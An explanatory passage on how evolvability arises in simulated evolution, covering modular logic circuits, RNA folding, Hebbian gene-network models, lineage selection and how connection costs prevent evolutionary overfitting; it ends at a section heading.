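Facilitated variation theory suggests that mutations are more likely to be useful if they change their own module a great deal and leave other modules alone. Parter and colleagues tested both ideas by mutating each module's genome positions one at a time and comparing the phenotype before and after.

In RNA, the modules are the arms and loops of the folded molecule, and a mutation's effect is the change in folding along each one. For the circuits, Parter and colleagues used a standard algorithm that divides a network into groups of densely connected gates. They compared the outputs of every gate for all 16 input combinations.

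| Median effect of a mutation | Fixed goal | Varying goals | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, own module | 0.12 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Circuits, other modules | 0.04 | 0.01 | Yes |
| RNA, own module | 0.28 | 0.36 | Yes |
| RNA, other modules | 0.057 | 0.053 | No |

Pleiotropy was much lower in varying-goal circuits than in fixed-goal ones. A mutation affected its own module about 14 times as much as the others, compared with about three times in fixed-goal circuits, mainly because its effect on other modules was three quarters smaller.

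The RNA molecules from the two histories differed mainly in how strongly a mutation affected its own arm. This effect was typically nearly 30 percent larger after a history of varying goals. Triggers that open or close a whole arm would contribute to this increase. Mutations had little effect on other arms under either history, as one would expect if every cloverleaf is modular regardless of its history.

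The lower pleiotropy in these circuits is partly another measure of their modularity. The algorithm divides any network into groups, but in a fixed-goal circuit many wires connect the groups and carry a mutation's effects from one to another.

Low pleiotropy should help most when a new module takes several mutations to build. For example, while a lineage is changing a module that compares x with y into one that computes x AND y, the rest of the circuit has to keep working, because selection eliminates lineages whose fitness falls too far.

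### Less genetic variation, not more

Gerhart and Kirschner also propose that the way animals are built makes fewer genetic changes lethal and so increases the genetic variation that a population carries. But in the simulations, populations that evolved under varying goals had less genetic variation than populations that evolved under a fixed goal.

Parter and colleagues measured variation as the entropy of each genome position across the population while the goal stayed the same. For RNA, they scaled it so that a position scores 1 if all four nucleotides are equally common and 0 if every molecule has the same nucleotide. They estimated the entropy of the whole genome by adding up these scores, which gives at most 76. The estimate is approximate because it ignores dependencies between positions.

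Many sequences can form an open loop in an RNA molecule, because the loop's nucleotides do not have to pair. The sequences in that region therefore varied widely when a fixed goal included an open loop. When Parter and colleagues alternated the goal between this shape and one with a hairpin in the same place, the successful loops were those that one mutation could turn into a hairpin. Most of the stem's nucleotides must already match in such a loop, so variation in that region fell sharply. Populations that had evolved under more goals also had less variation overall.

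Part of the loss of variation may have a simpler cause. After each change of goal, the descendants of a few successful mutants replace the rest of the population. But without recombination, these takeovers reduce variation along the whole genome, so they do not explain why the region that differed between the goals lost so much.

The varying-goal populations therefore adapted faster because each genome was already close to useful phenotypes, not because the populations had a greater variety of genomes to choose from.

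In other settings, diversity may matter more. Andreas Wagner's *Robustness and evolvability* (2008) distinguishes robust RNA sequences from robust RNA shapes. Mutations to a robust sequence produce less phenotypic variation, but a population with a robust shape can spread through that shape's neutral network and gain access to many different phenotypes. Triggers, by contrast, give access to a few particular phenotypes that past goals favored.

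Parter and colleagues also expect that varying goals could increase genetic variation in more complex models. This might happen if several subpopulations lived in different places and adapted by recombining their genomes, or if a genome were too small to hold all the information about past goals.

### From memory to generalization

Triggers can explain why the varying-goal circuits return quickly to past goals and succeed on new combinations, but not why they have an advantage on novel modules.

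Modular wiring is one explanation for why useful novelty is likely. Suppose x and y enter only one module, which has no other inputs and a single output. If a mutation changes a connection inside this module, the module still computes some function g′(x, y). The whole circuit then computes f(g′(x, y), h(w, z)), which belongs to the goal language even if no ancestor computed g′.

The four-gate XOR described earlier gives a concrete case. Its second gate receives x and the output of the first gate. If a mutation disconnects this gate from the first one and connects both of its inputs to x, it simply inverts x, and the module computes x OR y instead of x XOR y. With one changed connection, a G1 circuit now computes

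(x OR y) OR (w XOR z)

The comparison of w with z and the joining OR still work. In a circuit whose gates mix all four inputs, a similar change is more likely to produce a function that does not split into these parts.

Mutations can also connect one module to another, so modular wiring does not guarantee that new functions will have the form f(g(x, y), h(w, z)). Parter and colleagues listed the new functions in the neighborhoods of the best evolved circuits and calculated what share had this form. The share was higher for circuits evolved under varying goals than for those evolved under a fixed goal, in 40 simulations of each kind. They found no such enrichment in RNA.

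This pattern matches the results on unseen goals. The circuits had enriched neighborhoods, lower pleiotropy and an advantage on novel modules, while the RNA molecules had none of the three. But with only two systems, the match is weak evidence about what causes the advantage. Enriched neighborhoods and low pleiotropy may both result from modular wiring, and no experiment changed one while holding the other constant.

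The circuits with enriched neighborhoods also had a different history from the main example. Their goal alternated between G1 and (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), so only the function joining the two comparisons changed. Starting a population from hand-designed modular circuits, with no history of changing goals, would show how much modular wiring contributes by itself.

### A measure of facilitated variation

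Parter and colleagues also combined the amount and the kind of variation in a single number. They counted a neighboring phenotype as useful if it was new and had the same modular structure as past goals. For circuits, this means any function in the goal language except trivial ones, such as a constant output. The non-useful phenotypes are the trivial functions and those that do not split into the required parts. The measure is

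FV = (N₁ × d₁) / (N₂ × d₂)

N₁ is the number of neighbors with useful phenotypes, and d₁ is their average distance from the original phenotype. N₂ and d₂ are the same quantities for non-useful phenotypes. For circuits, distance is the share of truth-table rows that differ. Parter and colleagues included the distances in the formula so that large useful changes would count for more than small ones.

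The following example compares three imaginary circuits, each with 104 neighbors.

| Circuit | Neighbors with unchanged function | Useful neighbors (average distance) | Non-useful neighbors (average distance) | FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 44 | 20 (0.25) | 40 (0.25) | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |
| Q | 44 | 40 (0.375) | 20 (0.25) | 15 / 5 = 3 |
| R | 74 | 20 (0.25) | 10 (0.25) | 5 / 2.5 = 2 |

Circuit Q scores higher than P because more of its mutations produce useful functions, and those functions differ more from the original. Circuit R has the same number of mutations that produce useful functions as P, but scores four times as high only because it is more robust. Thirty mutations that would harm P have no effect on R.

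In the simulations, the measure increased under both fixed and varying goals, but significantly more under varying goals. Parter and colleagues attribute the increase under a fixed goal to growing robustness, which raises R relative to P. Because robustness can also raise the measure, an increase is not enough to show that more useful phenotypes have come within reach. The direct count of new functions in the neighborhood is clearer evidence.

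### The cost of staying adaptable

Circuits with high facilitated variation usually have more gates than circuits that evolve under one goal for a very long time, though the difference can be small. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009), populations that evolved under the constant goal (x EQ y) AND (w EQ z) reached a non-modular circuit with 11 gates, the fewest that can compute this function. The modular layout described earlier uses 12.

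G1 is the negation of that function, which requires 11 gates, so G1 needs at least 10. If nine were enough, adding an inverter would give a 10-gate circuit for the original function. The layout with separate modules uses 11 gates for G1, again at most one more than the minimum.

Even this small difference matters when extra gates lower fitness. Parter and colleagues started with populations that had evolved under varying goals and solved G1 perfectly. They then kept G1 as the constant goal and subtracted 0.2 from a circuit's fitness for each gate beyond ten. In 30 repeats, the measure of facilitated variation fell within a few tens of generations.

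They conclude that even slight selection for small circuits is enough to cause this loss, but the penalty in this experiment was strong. It lowered a circuit's score about as much as three wrong rows out of 16. A perfect circuit with 11 gates would score 0.8, less than a ten-gate circuit that gets three rows wrong. The strong penalty therefore partly explains how fast the decline was. Kouvaris and colleagues found that penalizing connections can help populations generalize, so not every penalty on complexity is harmful.

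Even without a penalty, a population evolving under a constant goal should gradually move away from the edge of its neutral network. Frequent goal changes prevent this because each change again favors the lineages that can still adapt.

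## How can selection that sees only the present prepare for later goals?

The genetic algorithm scored each circuit only on the current goal, yet populations that had evolved under varying goals were better prepared for later ones. One explanation is that ordinary selection for present fitness records regularities of past goals in the genome, much as training records them in a neural network. Another is that lineages that adapt quickly outlast slower ones over many changes of goal. Evolvability could also rise as a side effect of something unrelated to how the goals are built. All three processes could act at once, but they would produce different patterns of adaptation.

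### A gene network that can store the past

Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, worked out the learning explanation in a model of a gene regulatory network. Each organism inherits a list of numbers, G, which sets how active each gene is in the embryo, and a matrix, B, which describes how the genes affect each other. The entry bᵢⱼ is the strength with which gene j raises or lowers the activity of gene i. The pattern of activity, P, starts out equal to G and then changes step by step:

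P(t + 1) = P(t) + tanh(B·P(t)) − 0.2·P(t)

The middle term adds up the signals that each gene receives from the network. The S-shaped function tanh keeps each total between −1 and 1. The last term removes a fifth of the existing activity. After ten steps, P is the adult phenotype.

The goal is a target pattern, S, with a value of +1 or −1 for each trait. Fitness multiplies each adult trait by its target value and adds up the results:

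w = s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + … + sₙPₙ

A trait therefore adds to fitness if it has the right sign, and adds more if its expression is stronger.

### Why favored mutations follow Hebb's rule

Suppose that the network has no connections yet, and a mutation adds a small amount δ to bᵢⱼ. Gene i now receives a signal from gene j at every step, while every other gene develops as before. The activity of gene j shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step, as does whatever gene i has already received. Each of the ten signals therefore contributes about 0.8⁹ × δ × Gⱼ to the adult trait, and together they change fitness by

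Δw ≈ 10 × 0.8⁹ × δ × sᵢ × Gⱼ ≈ 1.34 × δ × sᵢ × Gⱼ

Selection keeps the mutation if this number is positive. If gene j already has the sign that the target requires, Gⱼ has the same sign as sⱼ, so the mutation is beneficial when δ has the same sign as sᵢ × sⱼ. Selection therefore makes connections more positive between genes that should have the same sign and more negative between genes that should have opposite signs.

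Neural networks can store patterns by the same rule. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together, and a simple version of this rule changes each connection in proportion to sᵢ × sⱼ. *Associative memory in gene regulation networks* concludes that selected changes to connections are "necessarily 'Hebbian'", because genes that selection favors together come to regulate each other.

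The derivation assumes that the embryonic values in G evolve faster than the connections. Otherwise, a gene that still has the wrong sign would cause selection to store the wrong correlation. The derivation also assumes that fitness keeps rewarding stronger expression after every trait has the right sign. Parter and colleagues' circuits do not meet this second assumption, because a circuit that computes its goal perfectly scores 1 and cannot improve.

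### Which correlations survive a change of goal

Take four traits and two targets that alternate equally often:

A = (+, +, +, +)

B′ = (+, +, −, −)

| Traits | Product under A | Product under B′ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Traits 3 and 4 have different values in the two targets, but they match each other in both. The connection between them therefore grows under both targets, while each connection across the two pairs of traits grows under one target and shrinks under the other. A genome without connections could not record that traits 3 and 4 match, because the trait-by-trait average of the two targets is (+, +, 0, 0), which contains no information about how those traits are related.

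The stored connections change the effects of mutations. Suppose a mutation makes trait 3 strongly negative in an embryo where trait 4 is weakly positive. The connection from trait 3 then pushes trait 4 toward a negative value during development, so a single mutation can change both traits.

This example cannot test generalization properly. Reversing every sign in G also reverses every sign in the adult, so a network that produces A and B′ can also produce their mirror images. These are the only other patterns in which traits 1 and 2 match and traits 3 and 4 match.

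Six traits in three matching pairs are enough to test whether development can reinforce a new combination. Suppose the population has met the targets (+, +, +), (+, +, −) and (+, −, +) equally often, where each sign stands for one pair. Summed over these targets, connections within pairs, including each gene's connection to itself, are 3, and connections between pairs are 1 or −1. The pattern (+, −, −) is neither a past target nor the mirror image of one. Every gene in it receives 6 units of support from itself and its partner and 4 units of opposition from the other pairs. The net support of 2 units is enough for development to reinforce the pattern, though it is less than the 6 or more that every gene receives in the past targets.

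### Evidence from the gene-network model

The mathematics gives the direction of each favored change, but a simulation is needed to show that these changes accumulate. *Reimplementation of "The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and Developmental Memory"* repeated two of Watson and colleagues' experiments. In one, the goal alternated between two patterns of eight traits every 2,000 generations for 800,000 generations. The evolved matrix closely matched the matrix that the Hebbian rule produced directly from the two patterns, and embryos with random values of G developed into past targets.

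Watson and colleagues also tested the model on pictures with either a loop or a stalk in each quadrant. After selection for some of these pictures, the network produced many different phenotypes with the same general features. The tanh function is essential for this kind of storage, because when each gene instead responds in proportion to its total signal, development tends to produce an average of past targets, even if that average has low fitness.

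A network can store only a limited number of separate patterns. As an extension, the reimplementation evolved networks under randomly chosen targets and counted how often random embryos developed into a target or its mirror image. With 16 traits, 96 percent did so when there were three targets, but only 2 percent when there were four. These figures are averages of only three runs, and capacity varied with the particular targets. Still, they suggest that adding unrelated goals soon exceeds what the connections can store, whereas goals that share correlations reinforce the same connections.

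### Finding better solutions on a rugged landscape

Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016) asked in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* whether such a network could help evolution escape poor solutions. They described evolution using a fitness landscape, in which similar phenotypes lie close together and fitter ones lie higher. On a rugged landscape, a lineage can climb a low peak and stop there, because every small change lowers its fitness.

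Their landscapes came from many preferences about pairs of traits, some for matching signs and others for opposite signs. These preferences can conflict. For example, if traits 1 and 2 should match, traits 2 and 3 should match, and traits 1 and 3 should differ, no phenotype satisfies all three.

One type of landscape had 40 traits, and because its preferences were random, many of them conflicted. The other had 100 traits, drawn as the black and white pixels of a ten-by-ten image of concentric squares. Each preference concerned two neighboring pixels and agreed with the image. Only the image and its negative satisfied every preference, but small patches could match either one, and a lineage could get stuck where patches of the two kinds met.

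Each simulation followed a single genotype through 1,600 episodes of 5,000 generations on the image landscape, or 4,000 episodes of 2,000 generations on the random one. Within an episode, a mutation to G replaced the existing value only if it raised fitness. After each episode, the program made a small change to each connection in B if the change was beneficial. It then started the next episode, keeping B but giving G new random values. The random restart represents a period in which selection on these traits stops and their values drift.

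For comparison, Kounios and colleagues ran evolution without connections, so that each gene controlled one trait. These runs did not improve from one episode to the next. With evolving connections, later episodes reached fitter phenotypes, and this held in 30 repeats on each type of landscape.

They also froze the connections at different stages and let 1,000 random embryos evolve on the same landscape for 40,000 generations, long enough for improvement to stop. On the image landscape, the most evolved network led every embryo to one of the two best phenotypes, while evolution without connections never found either in 1,000 attempts. On the random landscape, the evolved networks reached high peaks more reliably and were fitter on average, but evolution without connections could also find their best phenotypes.

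The network improved because some correlations were the same across different peaks while others varied. After about 100 episodes on the image landscape, the connections resembled the correlations that selection favored between neighboring pixels. Later, connections also evolved between pixels that had no direct effect on each other's contribution to fitness, and these were consistent with the complete image. The range of embryos that developed into the best phenotype grew before evolution had reached it.

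This is strong evidence that selection for immediate fitness can make later evolution more successful, but it is not a direct test of adaptation to unseen goals. The rule that assigned fitness never changed within a simulation, so the network helped evolution find new solutions to the same problem. Parter and colleagues tested how fast populations solved new problems.

The result also depended on how much the connections changed in each episode. When Kounios and colleagues fixed G at the concentric squares and let only the connections evolve, about 90 percent of random embryos eventually developed into that one image. A network that changes too much on one peak can overfit to it in the same way. Kounios and colleagues chose their settings to avoid this problem, which Kouvaris and colleagues studied in detail.

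### What "evolution learns" means

In this model, evolution learns in an exact sense. Selection changes the connections between genes in the same direction as the Hebbian rule changes connections in a neural network, with the same effect on later behavior. Evolution can then generalize only if the genome can represent a regularity that past and future goals share.

Each mutation spreads because of its effect on present fitness, not because selection looks ahead or favors genomes that will generalize. Draghi and Wagner (2008) argue that preparation for the future is therefore not a logical paradox, and that whether it works depends on how well past environments predict future ones. For example, if the network with four traits were given the target (+, +, +, −), its connection between traits 3 and 4 would oppose the change it needed.

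Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) describe a conventional evolutionary process in *Evolutionary Connectionism*. They acknowledge the obvious objection that if evolution only finds organisms that suit past environments, this seems to be nothing new. But the gene-network model shows how the results of this process can extend to phenotypes that selection never favored. It also shows when they cannot, for example when each gene controls a single trait.

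The comparison with learning is looser for Parter and colleagues' circuits. Their genomes encode wiring rather than adjustable connection strengths, and the derivation above does not yield the Hebbian rule from their fitness scores. Here "learning" refers to the result the populations achieved and does not identify the mechanism.

### Lineages that adapt faster

A lineage can also gain from being adaptable if it survives until the goal changes. Suppose that 5,000 circuits all compute G1 perfectly, but half are one mutation from G2 and the other half are two mutations away. When the goal changes to G2, the closer half produces about 17 perfect circuits in the next generation at Parter and colleagues' mutation rate, while the other half produces about one every nine generations. Descendants of the closer half will probably take over, carrying whatever made their ancestors adaptable.

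Some biologists have objected that this process, called lineage selection, requires competition between whole populations, since populations evolve and individuals do not. Draghi and Wagner reply that a model Günter Wagner published in 1981 had already shown otherwise. In that model, gene variants that alter how fast mean fitness rises can change in frequency within a single population while it adapts.

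Lineage selection has demanding requirements, however. In *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection*, Andreas Wagner (2022) illustrates them with mutators, gene variants that raise the mutation rate. A mutator can spread in bacteria that enter a new environment, because it is more likely to produce a beneficial mutation and then spreads along with it. But recombination can separate the mutator from the beneficial mutation. Once the population has adapted, most new mutations are harmful, and selection begins to remove the mutator.

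The simulations in *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue* support the view that environmental change is necessary. Mutators took over some populations when conditions deteriorated, but never in a constant environment.

Different lineages must also coexist when conditions change, which requires a large population or a high mutation rate. For robustness to mutation, Wagner gives this condition as N × μ > 1, where N is the population size and μ is the rate of neutral mutations per genome per generation. Some viruses and microbes meet it, but many animals and plants have too few mutations per generation. Lineage selection of this kind is therefore a less promising explanation for finch beaks than for adaptable bacteria.

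Parter and colleagues' populations were well suited to preparing for later goals because they produced many mutations in every generation and went through thousands of goal changes.

Lineage selection also occurs outside simulations. Wagner describes an experiment with *E. coli* in which two mutations were harmful at first but eventually spread through the population because they made further beneficial mutations possible. In another experiment, bacterial lineages exposed to changing conditions evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated thousands of times faster than before.

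These cases show that lineage selection can increase evolvability, but the gene-network model shows that it is not always necessary. In the simulations by Kounios and colleagues, the population has only one genotype at a time. A fitter mutant replaces it at once, and any other mutant disappears. Two lineages never go through the same change of conditions, so selection cannot favor the more adaptable one, yet evolvability still increased.

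That result does not rule out lineage selection in larger populations. Such selection may also help with unseen goals. A circuit that is one mutation away from G2 benefits only when G2 returns, but separate modules can help whenever the goal changes within a goal language. A lineage that wins repeatedly because of its modules also has an advantage on goals that none of its ancestors met.

### Evolvability as a side effect

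In *Evolutionary Capacitance Emerges Spontaneously during Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, Nelson and Masel (2018) also simulated evolution under conditions that excluded selection for evolvability. Each mutation spread to the whole population or disappeared before the next one arose. Evolvability still increased when the environment fluctuated, but Hebbian learning was not the cause.

Cells make mistakes when they read genes. For example, the machinery that builds a protein sometimes reads past the stop signal and adds material encoded by the sequence beyond it. That sequence is cryptic, meaning it normally has little or no effect on the phenotype. A mutation that destroys the stop signal would make the cell use the cryptic sequence every time it builds the protein.

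In Nelson and Masel's simulations, error rates rose after a change in the environment, because errors altered the phenotype quickly. The errors also exposed cryptic sequences to selection, which removed the most harmful ones, so later mutations that brought cryptic sequences into full use were less likely to be disastrous and more likely to help.

A little exposure is enough for this sorting. *Q&A: Evolutionary capacitance* explains that selection acts effectively on a variant when its effect on fitness exceeds 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size, a measure of how strongly chance affects a population. Suppose Nₑ is 10,000, which makes the threshold 0.0001, and cells express a cryptic sequence at 1 percent of the full level. If harm is proportional to expression, a sequence that would halve fitness at full expression reduces it by 0.005, and selection removes it. A sequence that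 would reduce fitness by 0.001 at full expression reduces it by only 0.00001 and can remain. The population therefore loses destructive variants and keeps mild ones, which are the usual material for adaptation.

Laboratory experiments on proteins partly support this idea. In *Mistranslation Reduces Mutation Load in Evolving Proteins through Negative Epistasis with DNA Mutations*, more frequent errors in protein production helped selection remove harmful mutations from a green fluorescent protein. Of the mutations that harmed green fluorescence, 74.5 percent also harmed yellow fluorescence, the next goal. Removing them made yellow fluorescence modestly easier to evolve.

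Selection for the current phenotype can, as a side effect, speed up adaptation to a later goal. Andreas Wagner and colleagues evolved a yellow fluorescent protein for four generations under strong, weak or no selection for yellow fluorescence, and then selected all populations strongly for green. The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow evolved green fluorescence faster and reached a higher level of it. Several mutations had made the protein fold more reliably, which immediately increased its yellow fluorescence and also made it more tolerant of later mutations.

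Wagner does not regard this as purely a side effect, because greater tolerance of mutations accounted for more than 75 percent of each mutation's benefit. Direct selection on brightness and indirect selection on robustness seem to have worked together. The populations had evolved under only one goal before the change to green, so their advantage could not have come from learning what several past goals had in common.

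### Telling the explanations apart

The boundary between learning and side effects depends partly on definitions. Kounios and colleagues describe evolvability as a by-product of selection for immediate fitness. Their result differs from Nelson and Masel's in that the evolved connections matched the structure of the landscape. A population that has only lost its most harmful variants should adapt better to many kinds of goals, including goals unlike any in its past.

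Here "general side effect" means an improvement that does not depend on structure shared by past goals.

| Observation | Learning by ordinary selection | Lineage selection | General side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one genotype exists at a time | Evolvability can still rise | Evolvability cannot rise this way | Evolvability can still rise |
| Past goals share no structure | Little or no advantage on unseen goals | Fast return to past goals is possible | Advantage on unseen goals is possible |
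| Next goal is random | No advantage expected | No advantage expected, unless lineages won by mutating more | Advantage expected |
| Most revealing measurement | Genome reflects correlations shared by past goals | Winning lineages were closer to the new goal before the change | Fewer mutations are severely harmful |

Parter and colleagues' varying-goal circuits did no better than fixed-goal circuits on random truth tables, so a general side effect is unlikely to explain most of their advantage on other goals. The circuits' fast switching between unrelated goals fits lineage selection, because a lineage close to both solutions would win each time the goal changed. But learning and lineage selection make similar predictions about modular goals, and the large populations in these experiments allowed both.

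Following a single circuit would remove lineage selection, but one circuit might rarely solve a new goal within 20 generations, and its failure would be weak evidence about learning. A better test would keep the population large but, just before each goal change, fill it with copies of one randomly chosen circuit that solves the current goal. Ordinary selection could still shape the circuits between goal changes, but adaptable lineages could no longer outcompete others when the goal changed. If the populations still gained an advantage on goals such as (x AND y) OR (w XOR z), lineage selection across goal changes would not be necessary for generalization in circuits either.

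## When does evolution memorize its past instead of learning the regularity?

Selection for present fitness can record what past goals had in common, but it also records coincidences. If a population has evolved under only three goals, some unrelated traits will have matched in most of them by chance, and the Hebbian process strengthens the connections between those traits. Evolution overfits when such coincidences shape the genome so strongly that the population becomes worse at reaching other goals of the same kind. Kouvaris and colleagues used the gene-network model to study when this happens and what prevents it.

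### Three goals out of eight

The simulated organisms have 16 traits, arranged in four modules of four. Each module has two useful states, with opposite signs in every trait. In the insect drawings, one module produces front wings when its traits are (+, +, −, −) and no front wings when they are (−, −, +, +). Its other 14 states are useless under every goal.

Four modules with two useful states each give 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Kouvaris and colleagues count each pattern and its mirror image as one, which leaves a class of eight, the goal language. The five of these that are never goals during evolution are new-combination goals.

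Fitness is a benefit minus a cost:

fitness = ½ (1 + P·S / 16) − λ × cost

P·S is the same measure of fit to the target as in Watson and colleagues' model, with each adult trait scaled between −1 and 1. The benefit is 1 for a perfect match and 0.75 for a phenotype with three of its four modules right. The cost depends on the strengths of the network's 256 connections, and λ sets its weight, which is zero in the first experiments.

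Only one genotype exists at a time, as in the simulations by Kounios and colleagues, so lineage selection cannot contribute to the results.

To find out what a network had learned, Kouvaris and colleagues froze its connections, let 5,000 random embryos develop, and counted how often each pattern appeared. They then measured how far these shares were from an ideal:

error = sum of (O − E)² / E

O is the observed share of a pattern and E is its ideal share. The training error compares the network with an ideal that produces the three past goals equally often. For the test error, the ideal produces all eight patterns of the class equally often, so E is 1/8 for each.

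By this formula, pure memory is worse than no learning. A network that produces only the three past goals, in equal shares, has a test error of 1.67. A network without connections has an error of about 1, because its random embryos almost never develop into any of the eight patterns.

### How often the goal changes

Kouvaris and colleagues first varied only the time between changes of goal, keeping the total at 24 million generations.

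| Goal changes every | What random embryos develop into |
|---|---|
| 2 generations | One pattern, an average of the three past goals |
| 40,000 generations | The three past goals and, less often, three new patterns from the class |
| 2 million generations | The first two goals |
| 4 million generations | The first goal |

When the goal changes every two generations, the connections don't have time to adapt to any one goal, and the network settles on the more common state of each module. This average pattern has three of its four modules right under each of the three goals, so it always scores 0.75. A phenotype that matches one past goal perfectly has only two modules right under each of the others, so it averages 0.67. The average pattern is also one of the five unseen goals, but a network that can produce only that pattern has not learned how the modules combine.

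Very slow changes fail for the opposite reason. During the first 4 million generations, the connections become so strong that every embryo develops into the first goal. Each of the other two goals later gets two periods of the same length, but by then the network cannot produce the variation that selection needs.

Machine learning researchers call both failures underfitting, because the network has not learned even its past goals. A wide range of intermediate rates avoids underfitting, but no rate produced the whole class. Even at 40,000 generations, past goals were much more common than new patterns.

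These rates can't be compared with those for the logic circuits, where switching every 20 generations was enough. A mutation in this model changes each connection by at most 0.000026, while flipping one bit in a circuit's genome can rewire a gate.

### Overfitting takes time

For the remaining experiments, Kouvaris and colleagues changed the goal every 20,000 generations and went through the three goals 150 times, or 9 million generations in total. Under changing goals alone, the training and test errors both fell at first, but then the test error rose while the training error kept falling. According to an earlier version of the study, the test error began rising after about 25 rounds. Until then, the network had mostly been losing patterns outside the class. Afterward, it also lost patterns inside the class that had never been goals.

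Selection can continue past the turning point because a stronger connection that makes the network produce the current goal more reliably raises fitness now, even if it prevents the network from producing a phenotype that would be useful later.

Machine learning has several remedies for overfitting, and Kouvaris and colleagues tested whether three of them have counterparts in evolution. For the first, they added noise to each trait's target value in every generation, as if the environment fluctuated slightly. The other two are penalties on connections, one proportional to the square of each connection's strength (L2 regularization) and the other to its absolute value (L1 regularization).

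| Condition | Test error over time | Resulting network |
|---|---|---|
| Changing goals alone | Falls, then rises | Mostly past goals |
| Noise, at the best level | Falls to 0.34, rises much later | New patterns somewhat more common |
| Cost on squared strengths | Falls, then holds steady | Similar to noise |
| Cost on absolute strengths | Falls to 0 | All eight patterns equally common |

Noise slowed the growth of the connections without stopping it, so it only delayed the overfitting. The squared cost limited how strong connections could become. Its effect was much like stopping evolution at the turning point, another standard remedy in machine learning. Only the cost on absolute strengths led to a network that produced the whole class.

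The variety of phenotypes fell in every case. The random embryos could initially develop into any of 2¹⁶ combinations of signs, or 16 bits of variety. The network that generalized perfectly kept 4 bits, one for each module that could vary independently, and the networks that overfitted kept less. Generalization therefore came from losing the right variation, much as Parter and colleagues' adaptable populations had less genetic variation than the others.

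Kouvaris and colleagues also tested how quickly the networks adapted, which is a different ability from producing the right patterns from random embryos. They kept the connections fixed and let the embryonic values evolve toward each of the eight goals for up to 2,500 generations, with 1,000 runs per goal. Networks from all three remedies adapted faster than those from changing goals alone, and networks with the cost on absolute strengths were the fastest. In the other three conditions, networks could not reach one goal because development never produced it.

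### Why the cost on absolute strengths works

Kouvaris and colleagues explain that accidental correlations are weaker than real ones, so a suitable penalty removes them first. A rough calculation, not from their paper, shows how much weaker the accidental ones are with three goals.

Suppose each module has two opposite states, + and −. Across three goals, each module then has a history of three signs, such as (+, +, −). Two modules with the same history look like a single large module. So do two modules with opposite histories, because a negative connection can tie two traits together as tightly as a positive one. This leaves 2³ / 2 = 4 distinct histories, so three goals can distinguish at most four modules.

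Two traits in the same module have the same relation under every goal, so their average correlation is 1 or −1. If the traits belong to modules with distinct histories, their relation is the same under two goals and reversed under the third. Three values of +1 or −1 can't sum to zero, so the average in this case is 1/3 or −1/3.

The three goals that Kouvaris and colleagues chose use all four histories:

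| Module | First goal | Second goal | Third goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − |
| 2 | + | − | − |
| 3 | + | + | + |
| 4 | + | − | + |

Modules 1 and 2, for example, match under the first and third goals but not the second, so their average is 1/3. Modules 1 and 4 match only under the first, so their average is −1/3. All six pairs have one of these two values, whereas in the full class the modules vary independently and every correlation is zero.

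Suppose that strengthening a connection from zero brings a benefit of k times the size of the average correlation, as the Hebbian derivation suggests. A penalty on absolute strength is the same for every unit of strength, including the first. If this penalty is between k/3 and k per unit, it is smaller than the benefit of connections within modules but larger than the benefit of connections between modules. Connections between modules then stay at zero, so the network doesn't store the accidental correlations.

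A penalty on squared strength is almost zero for a very weak connection, so every connection with some benefit grows until the rising penalty cancels that benefit. Both the accidental and the real connections end up weaker, and the ratio between their strengths stays at about one to three. Likewise, in the evolved networks, noise and the squared penalty left the relative strengths of the connections about the same, while the penalty on absolute strengths eliminated the connections between modules.

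The calculation also implies that if the cost exceeds k, even the real connections disappear. Kouvaris and colleagues found perfect generalization for λ from about 0.15 to 0.35, but at 0.4 the network learned nothing. If the upper limit is just below 0.4, the lower limit should be about a third of that, or 0.13, which fits the observed range. Part of this agreement may be luck, because each mutation changes all 256 connections at once and the connections affect each other's benefits.

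### The pattern that went missing

The same approximation shows which goal was unreachable. Summed over the three goals, connections within modules have strength 3 and connections between modules have strength 1, either positive or negative, as in the earlier example with three pairs of traits. In any pattern from the class, a gene receives 4 × 3 = 12 units of support from the four genes in its module, itself included. Each of the other three modules adds or subtracts 4 units.

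| Patterns | Support for each gene |
|---|---|
| The three past goals | 16 in every module |
| Four of the unseen goals | 24 in one module, 8 in the other three |
| The last unseen goal, (−, +, +, −) | 0 in every module |

In the last pattern, the other modules fully cancel the support a gene gets from its own module. This pattern combines the less common states of modules 1, 2 and 4, which is also how Kouvaris and colleagues describe the missing pattern. They count three new patterns under changing goals alone, but if only one pattern were missing, there would be four, which is also the result of the calculation.

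The squared cost could not bring this pattern back because it weakens all connections in proportion, so a pattern with zero support still has zero support afterward. When there are no connections between modules, every pattern in the class has the same support.

More varied experience would also have solved the problem. If the missing pattern had been a fourth goal, every pair of modules would have matched under two goals and differed under two, so the accidental correlations would have canceled exactly without a cost.

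In the earlier version of their study, Kouvaris and colleagues tested all 65,536 possible sets of past goals, counting mirror images separately and calculating the connections by Hebb's rule instead of evolving them. A penalty on the absolute strength of connections improved generalization in most cases, but it had no effect when the set contained only one or two patterns. With two goals, modules can have only two distinct histories, so the four modules look like two at most. The false correlation between modules with the same history is as strong as a real correlation, so no penalty can remove the false one and keep the real one.

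With more than half of the 16 patterns, a well-chosen cost always led to perfect generalization. This is because any two modules have the same relation in exactly 8 patterns, so any set of nine must include at least one where their relation differs.

Some sets of 4, 8 or 12 patterns were enough for evolution to learn the regularity even without a cost. The accidental correlations among four modules can all cancel only when the number of patterns is a multiple of four. So what a population can learn depends on both how many goals it has met and which ones.

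These results are strong for new combinations, but they do not extend to novel modules. If a new goal reverses only one trait in a module, the connections within that module push the trait back toward its old value, even in the network that generalizes perfectly. Reaching such a goal would require changing the connections. Parter and colleagues' circuits had an advantage on novel modules, so this model leaves out some of what made those circuits adaptable.

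### Connection costs without changing goals

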